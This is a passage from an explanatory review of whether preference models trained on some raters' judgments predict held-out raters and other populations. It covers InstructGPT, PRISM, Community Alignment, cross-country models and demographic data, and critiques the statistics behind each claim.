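Both tests used people from the same two vendors, which limits how much the new raters could differ from those who supplied training data. In the five-group test, the held-out group had also passed OpenAI's screening, received the same training as the other groups and shared a chat room with them. A preference model trained on four groups may therefore have predicted the fifth group's preferences partly because all five had received the same training.

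The held-out raters who compared finished models had less in common with the training raters. But Ouyang and colleagues describe only one set of instructions for the final evaluations, so both groups probably followed it and shared any bias it introduced. It's unclear whether the held-out raters could use the chat room.

OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says the models "haven't solely overfit" to the training raters' preferences, which allows for some overfitting. It also calls for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do. The InstructGPT paper describes its study of held-out raters as preliminary.

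Neither the paper nor its appendices report several facts that would help readers judge the results:

- how many held-out raters there were
- how much individual raters' preferences varied, or how accurately the preference models predicted each person
- whether held-out and training raters judged the same outputs
- whether the prompts in the five-group test overlapped between training and testing.

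The drop in accuracy on new raters could look too small if the prompts they rated came from customers whose other requests were in the training data. The preference model would already have learned what makes a good answer for those customers, which could make up for having no data from the new raters. If accuracy for the training groups was measured on prompts from entirely new customers, the comparison would be unfair to those groups.

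The 2.8-point gap could also overstate the effect of changing raters. Raters wrote a fifth of the preference model's training prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues don't report whether raters judged answers to their own prompts. If raters did, leaving out a group would also have removed its members' prompts from the training data. The preference model would then have been tested on new raters and new prompt writers at once, and some of the gap could come from the prompts. Outside researchers can't check this by repeating the analysis, because Ouyang and colleagues did not release the data or code needed to reproduce the main results.

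### A test that separates new raters from new prompts

A better study would divide both the raters and the prompts before collecting judgments. Researchers would recruit one pool of raters, give them all the same instructions, and randomly assign some to a training group and the rest to a held-out group. They would divide the prompts by customer, as OpenAI did. The training raters would then judge answers to the training prompts, and the researchers would train a preference model on those judgments.

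For the test, the researchers would generate fresh pairs of answers to both the training prompts and the new prompts, because the preference model might have memorised the old pairs. Raters from both groups would judge all the pairs, giving four accuracy figures, one for each combination of rater group and prompt set. The numbers below are invented to show how to read these figures.

| Answers being judged | Training raters | Held-out raters |
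|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to training prompts | 76% | 73% |
| Answers to new prompts | 72% | 69% |

In this example, the model loses 3 points with new raters and 4 points with new prompts, and neither loss depends on the other. A study that measured only the top-left and bottom-right figures would find a 7-point loss but couldn't tell how much came from new raters and how much from new prompts. If the bottom-right figure were 62% instead of 69%, the combined loss would be larger than the sum of the separate losses. That could happen if the preference model had learned its training raters' tastes only for certain kinds of request, such as how formal they think a business email should be.

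If both groups were given the same pairs and held-out raters again agreed with each other more often than training raters did, easier material could not explain the difference.

The study could measure the effect of screening separately by giving all the held-out raters the screening test and including even those who failed. If the preference model were equally accurate for training raters and for held-out raters who passed, but much less accurate for those who failed, the problem would be which raters the developer selects.

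A study would need enough held-out raters to detect a loss as small as InstructGPT's 2.8 points. If the preference model's accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, eight held-out raters give a standard error of 5/√8, or 1.8 points, before counting any error from the training group. A real loss of that size could then easily go unnoticed. Forty held-out raters would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points. With a few hundred judgments from each person, the researchers could also publish the model's accuracy for each rater, which would identify anyone whose choices it predicts little better than chance.

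## Do preference models carry over to raters from other populations?

InstructGPT's held-out raters came from the same vendors as its training raters, so testing on them couldn't show whether a preference model works for people who would never have signed up with those vendors. Newer datasets include many more people and record who made each judgment. Researchers have used these datasets to train preference models on some people's judgments and test them on other people's, and to compare countries and demographic groups.

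### Held-out people on PRISM

Many of these tests use PRISM, the dataset in which Raj studied rater offsets. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that PRISM's creators recruited crowdworkers in late 2023 and sought a wide range of countries and backgrounds, with census-representative samples for the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and judged the answers.

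Raj trained the preference model behind the offset study on 21,474 choices by 1,113 participants and tested it on 5,402 choices by 278 others. It predicted 64.00% of the test choices correctly, about three percentage points more than a much smaller model.

The 5.6-point gap between this result and InstructGPT's 69.6% can't be attributed to the wider pool of raters, because almost everything else also differs between the two tests. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test, received training and mostly judged everyday writing tasks. PRISM's participants had no such preparation, and people probably disagree more about abortion than about a product description. The highest achievable accuracy on PRISM is also unknown, because only one person judged each prompt and agreement between raters can't be calculated. If two participants would have agreed only 65% of the time, 64.00% could be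 close to the best possible score.

To find out how much less accurate a preference model is for new raters, researchers need its accuracy on new choices by the raters it was trained on, measured in the same way. Raj reports 68.3% accuracy for 1,394 participants, but about 80% of them had supplied training data, and that data may have included some of the choices the model was predicting.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, made a proper comparison between raters seen in training and new raters. They randomly divided 1,287 PRISM participants into two halves, and did the same with 40 raters who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models on some of one half's choices, then tested them on that half's remaining choices and on the other half's choices. For the Reddit summaries, they used only 100 training choices per person. They averaged the results over 20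 different random divisions.

| Preference model | PRISM, training raters | PRISM, held-out raters | Reddit, training raters | Reddit, held-out raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, no further training | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| One shared model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Adapted to each person | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Adapted, newer starting model | 65.3% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

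The shared model lost 0.1 points on PRISM and nothing on the Reddit summaries, compared with 2.8 points for InstructGPT's preference models. It may have lost less because it was a small addition to an existing preference model, with little capacity to memorise its training raters' habits. The 40 Reddit raters also belonged to a single pool with shared training, so their result provides little evidence about other populations. PRISM's participants were much more varied, but the random division put the same mixture of people in both halves.

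The adapted models combine two scoring functions and give each person their own weights for the two. Training picks starting weights that a few examples from a new person can quickly improve. Each held-out PRISM participant supplied about three conversations for this, and each held-out Reddit rater supplied 50 choices, so these raters were no longer entirely new to the model. Adapting to individual tastes brought a measurable but very small improvement. Cai and colleagues' best results on held-out raters are 1.0 and 1.8 points above the shared model. Part of that gain seems to come from a newer starting model, since the gains with the older one are 0.7 and 1.2 points.

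The adapted model may still predict some people's choices much less accurately than its average suggests. For the 10% of held-out PRISM participants it predicted worst, accuracy was 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. But selecting the worst results exaggerates the problem. Suppose the model were equally accurate for everyone, at 64.9%, and each person had 15 independent test choices. Individual results would then have a standard deviation of √(0.649 × 0.351/15), or 12 percentage points, and the lowest tenth would average about 43% by chance alone. Several choices from one conversation are not independent, which would lower that figure further. Most of the apparent failure could therefore be chance, and identifying the people whose choices the model really predicts poorly would take many more choices per person.

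### How much preference is shared?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to separate what people like in common from what each person likes individually. An existing preference model converts each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. To score the answer, the researchers multiply every number by a weight and add up the results. A set of 4,096 weights is called a direction, and it works like a description of somebody's taste. In their method,

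a person's direction = the shared direction + that person's deviation

The method learns both parts from choices, using the Bradley–Terry rule. The researchers can then predict a person's choices with a direction fitted to everyone, to that person, or to a random other person. If tastes differ in ways the method can detect, a person's own direction should predict their choices better than someone else's.

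For artificial raters with deliberately conflicting tastes, a rater's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another rater's. For real people, the difference was about zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of new choices, 17 points better than chance. When Eldagla and colleagues set every person's deviation to zero, accuracy changed by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. Even a half-point change would be only 3% of the 17 points, so almost everything the model had learned about people's preferences was shared across people.

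The model still got a third of the choices wrong, so that result doesn't mean 97% of human preference is shared. Some of those errors must come from people choosing inconsistently. If these raters were as inconsistent as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated only 68% of their choices, even a perfect model of each person would be wrong about a fifth of the time. The remaining errors could come from individual tastes that the method missed or from shared tastes that it failed to learn.

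Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method might have hidden individual tastes. Removing its penalty on large deviations made no difference, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 200 choices. They also added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data by giving two groups of people opposite tastes. With 15 choices per person, individual directions then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared direction. But the artificial disagreement was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, so this check shows only that the method would have found a strong difference in taste. It could have missed a mild preference for shorter answers.

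They then tested predictions for people who had supplied no training data. A shared direction fitted to 140 Community Alignment raters predicted 66.6% of the choices of 60 others, compared with 63.8% for the existing preference model. Adapting the shared direction to each new person with five of their choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and with 50 choices accuracy was 66.1%, still below that of the unadapted direction. Cai and colleagues got a small gain from adaptation, perhaps because they trained their starting weights to be adapted.

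A formatting error can easily invalidate such tests, as happened with LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. Its released code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation, and LoRe's accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. Testing on held-out people wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because their data had the same brackets.

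### Changing the people and changing the dataset

Eldagla and colleagues also randomly split 941 Community Alignment raters in half and fitted a shared direction to each half. In a separate test, they used a direction fitted to PRISM to predict the choices of 200 Community Alignment raters.

| Whose choices the model predicted | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the 941 raters | The same people's other choices | 67.2% |
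| Half of the 941 raters | The other half | 67.0% |
| The 200 raters | The same people's other choices | 70.5% |
| The 200 raters | Nothing beyond the existing model | 63.6% |
| The 200 raters | PRISM participants | 59.8% |

Swapping one half of the raters for the other reduced performance by 0.2 points, while swapping one dataset for another reduced it by 10.7. For these raters, the direction learned from PRISM did worse than the existing model without any further training.

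It's unclear how much of this loss comes from the difference in raters, because the two datasets also have different prompts, and their answers came from different models with different instructions. The loss is a reason to be careful when using a preference model in a new setting, but measuring how far the tastes of the two populations differ would require both groups to judge the same answers.

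### The answers on offer limit what a model can learn

A preference model cannot learn that raters want different things if the answers they compared did not differ in that respect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, some users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every answer is secular, a religious rater will pick the warmest or best written, and a secular rater will probably pick the same one, so the dataset will record agreement.

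Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens with everyday prompts. They surveyed 15,000 people, representative of the same five countries, who each chose among four answers to each of 20 prompts on subjects such as travel and writing. One answer came straight from a language model. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each extreme and one in between. They used two dimensions from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing personal freedom ("self-expression").

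In every country, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions. Most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. The researchers then collected answers from 21 language models. In English, nearly all models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their positions matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Developers usually run a model several times to get answers for raters to compare. Among sets of four answers produced this way, only 15% had at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% had at least one that expressed survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention any particular value. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because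 one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They used it to produce three of the four opening answers for each conversation in Community Alignment.

If two groups of raters agree about everything except tradition, on which they have opposite preferences, a preference model trained on one group will be less accurate for the other. On pairs that differ in tradition, a model that is right 75% of the time for the first group is right 25% of the time for the second, a loss of 50 percentage points. It loses no accuracy on other pairs. If exactly one answer in a set of four is traditional, three of the six possible pairs differ in tradition and are subject to this loss.

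| How the four answers are produced | Sets with a traditional answer | Pairs that differ in tradition | Overall loss with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model four times | 15% | 7.5% | 3.75 points |
| Asking for diverse values | 60% | 30% | 15 points |

The groups disagree equally in both rows. With ordinary answers, the loss is only about a point larger than InstructGPT's, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model carries over well.

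Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach language models each of the four values. They prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: several from repeated runs of one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and several from one model asked to express diverse values. GPT-4o then chose the answer in each pair that better expressed the value. They trained models on these choices with three standard methods, and also tried showing a model ten examples instead.

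The trained models beat the originals in little more than half of comparisons with either of the ordinary sets of answers, and in about 70% to 90% with the diverse answers. The same AI judge labelled the training data and graded the results, with no human preferences involved, so the experiment is a poor guide to what people want. It is still a good test of the answers, because the judge always favoured the same value. Disagreement or wavering among raters therefore can't explain why training failed with the ordinary answers, which leaves only the answers themselves and the judge's errors as possible causes.

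### Do people agree, or were the answers too alike?

A preference model might lose little accuracy with new raters because people mostly like the same answers, or because the answers they rated were so similar that people with different tastes had nothing to disagree about.

PRISM alone can't show which explanation is right. Its answers came from 21 models, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that they still weren't varied enough to reveal differences in values. We would therefore expect the shared model's tiny loss in Cai and colleagues' test under either explanation.

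Community Alignment is a better test because its answers were designed to bring out disagreement. If similar answers alone explained the small losses, individual directions should have worked noticeably better on this dataset. Eldagla and colleagues found no improvement, which is evidence that people share much of what they like.

But their test may have missed some of the disagreement. They used only English conversations, which would have excluded most people who wrote in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Their 4,096 numbers came from a preference model already trained on pooled judgments, so it may have kept little information about religion or politics. A person's values also matter for only some requests. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death may have no unusual tastes in recipes, and an average over all their choices would hide the few that differ from other people's.

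The survey of 15,000 people is the best evidence that the answers people are shown matter, because people shown clearly different answers chose differently. It also suggests why one shared model works as well as it does. Most people were near the middle on both dimensions, so a model that favours balanced answers will satisfy many of them but regularly disappoint a minority at each end.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. People largely agree on what makes an ordinary answer good, such as whether it addresses the question, and ordinary answers differ mostly in those ways. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a model to summarise Reddit posts, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model should discuss death, family or religion. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the same people to judge both ordinary and deliberately varied answers to the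 same prompts, then measuring whether a model's accuracy drops more with new raters on the varied answers than on the ordinary ones, and by how much.

### From one country to another

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports separate preference models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Each is an existing preference model trained further on the choices of 85% of that country's participants in PRISM and tested on those of the other 15%. The table compares accuracy before and after this training.

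| Existing preference model | Average accuracy before country training | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (smaller and older) | 58.55% | 62.12% |
| Tülu 3 | 62.55% | 62.86% |

Training on local data improved only the weaker model, bringing it about level with where the stronger one, Tülu 3, started. If countries had strongly distinctive tastes, both models should have improved. The weaker model probably learned mostly what people in general like about answers, which Tülu 3 already predicted well. Training on an equal number of choices from other countries would have tested this.

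Results for single countries varied more. With Tülu 3, training raised accuracy for New Zealand by 4.1 points and lowered it for South Africa by 1.9. But a country with 40 participants would have only six people in its test group, so one or two unusual people could produce differences of this size. All participants wrote in English, which may exclude the Mexicans and Chileans whose preferences differ most from those of Australians. The main results also don't include the most direct test of transfer, measuring how well the Chilean model predicts Australians' choices.

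*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoided crowdworkers' limited coverage by starting from a values survey with representative samples in 92 countries. AI models turned the replies of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial preferences. For each preference, an AI model invented a situation, an answer that fitted the person's survey replies and a contrasting answer. For example, if someone had said that family mattered more to them than leisure, the preferred answer might advise a user to cancel a trip and visit their parents.

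The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train a separate language model for each of five countries. They tested three of these models with 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan who had not helped produce the data. The evaluators compared answers from their country's model with answers from a baseline.

| Baseline | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
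| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% (not significant) | Not tested | 57% (not significant) |

These figures are the estimated chance that an evaluator picked the *PLURAL* model's answer as more typical of values commonly held in their country. They don't measure preference, since an Indian evaluator could pick an answer as typically Indian but personally dislike it. Agarwal and colleagues also used the 36 prompts on which an AI judge had found the largest gaps between the two models, so the difference would be harder to notice in ordinary use.

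The models for different countries also differed much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real cultural profiles. Some of the improvement in India may therefore come from a general shift that would have pleased the Brazilian evaluators too. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers instead kept 30%. The data contained more information about national differences than either method used.

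### When do demographic data help?

Developers rarely have a new user's past choices, but they may know the user's age, gender or country. This information can help if groups differ consistently in the judgment the model has to predict.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) predicted individual ratings with a model that sends each text through different sub-networks depending on the rater's demographics. The model worked particularly well for ratings of toxic comments, offensive comments and doctors' communication with patients. Raters disagreed a lot about all three, and age was the strongest demographic predictor. For ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, which demographics influenced little, an ordinary language model trained on the same data did better.

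This is only partial evidence about new raters. Depending on the dataset, 40% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and the test data, and the model also learned something about each of them individually. The toxicity data, with 17,172 raters and the smallest overlap, is the closest to a test on new raters.

Demographics have been less useful for predicting which answer a person will prefer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI judges predicted PRISM participants' choices with and without a demographic description of the person. The description raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0%, but a 70-billion-parameter model got 54.4% without it and 53.9% with it. Giving the larger model examples of the person's earlier choices raised its accuracy to 57.8%.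 If a developer can collect only one kind of information, past choices are more useful than demographics.

Group averages predict individuals poorly when people within a group differ widely. In Raj's study, for example, gender explained only 1.8% of the variation in rater offsets. Knowing a person's gender would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing their offset by about 1%, since √(1 − 0.018) ≈ 0.99.

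Descriptions that people write themselves can be just as uninformative. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, gives the example of a retired man aged 55 to 64 with a vocational education. Asked about his preferences, he wrote that people are stronger when they work together. This would give a preference model little basis for predicting whether he likes long or short answers.

Demographic data are still useful for checking whether a model serves some groups worse than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven preference models score the possible replies to opinion-poll questions, then compared the scores with how 60 groups of Americans had replied. The models differed greatly in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). They matched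 Southerners and people with less formal education best. Telling the models which group to represent didn't correct the imbalance.

Elle's method turns scores into percentages, so a model whose scores are all similar will produce percentages like those of an evenly divided group. It will then best match the groups whose members are evenly divided. Part of the consistent order could come from this rather than from whose tastes the models learned. A more direct check would be to test how well the models predict each group's choices between real answers.

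### Datasets that select for disagreement

Some researchers remove the choices on which people are likely to agree. Ryan and colleagues built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by people who compared two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five choices and prompts that an AI model labelled as suitable for personalisation, then kept only the pairs of answers on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This left 723 PRISM participants and 131 Chatbot Arena users.

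The filtering makes sense for comparing personalisation methods, since personalisation can't help on pairs where everybody wants the same answer. But it overstates how much people differ in general and how much personalisation would help. Giving the 70-billion-parameter judge examples of past choices improved its accuracy on the filtered PRISM data by 3.4 points. If such pairs made up a quarter of ordinary use and personalisation did nothing for the rest, the overall gain would be less than one point.

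The benchmark's results also don't show how well preference models predict held-out raters. A shared preference model did well, reaching 64.3% on the PRISM portion, but its training data included other choices by the people in the test.

Training only on disagreements does more damage. In one experiment, Oh and colleagues tried to isolate what was distinctive about each country by keeping only the choices in which its participants had contradicted the existing preference model. Because every remaining example contradicted the model, training taught Tülu 3 to reverse its judgments. Participants had agreed with the original model most of the time, so its average accuracy on all of the countries' choices fell from 62.6% to 39.1%, which is worse than guessing.
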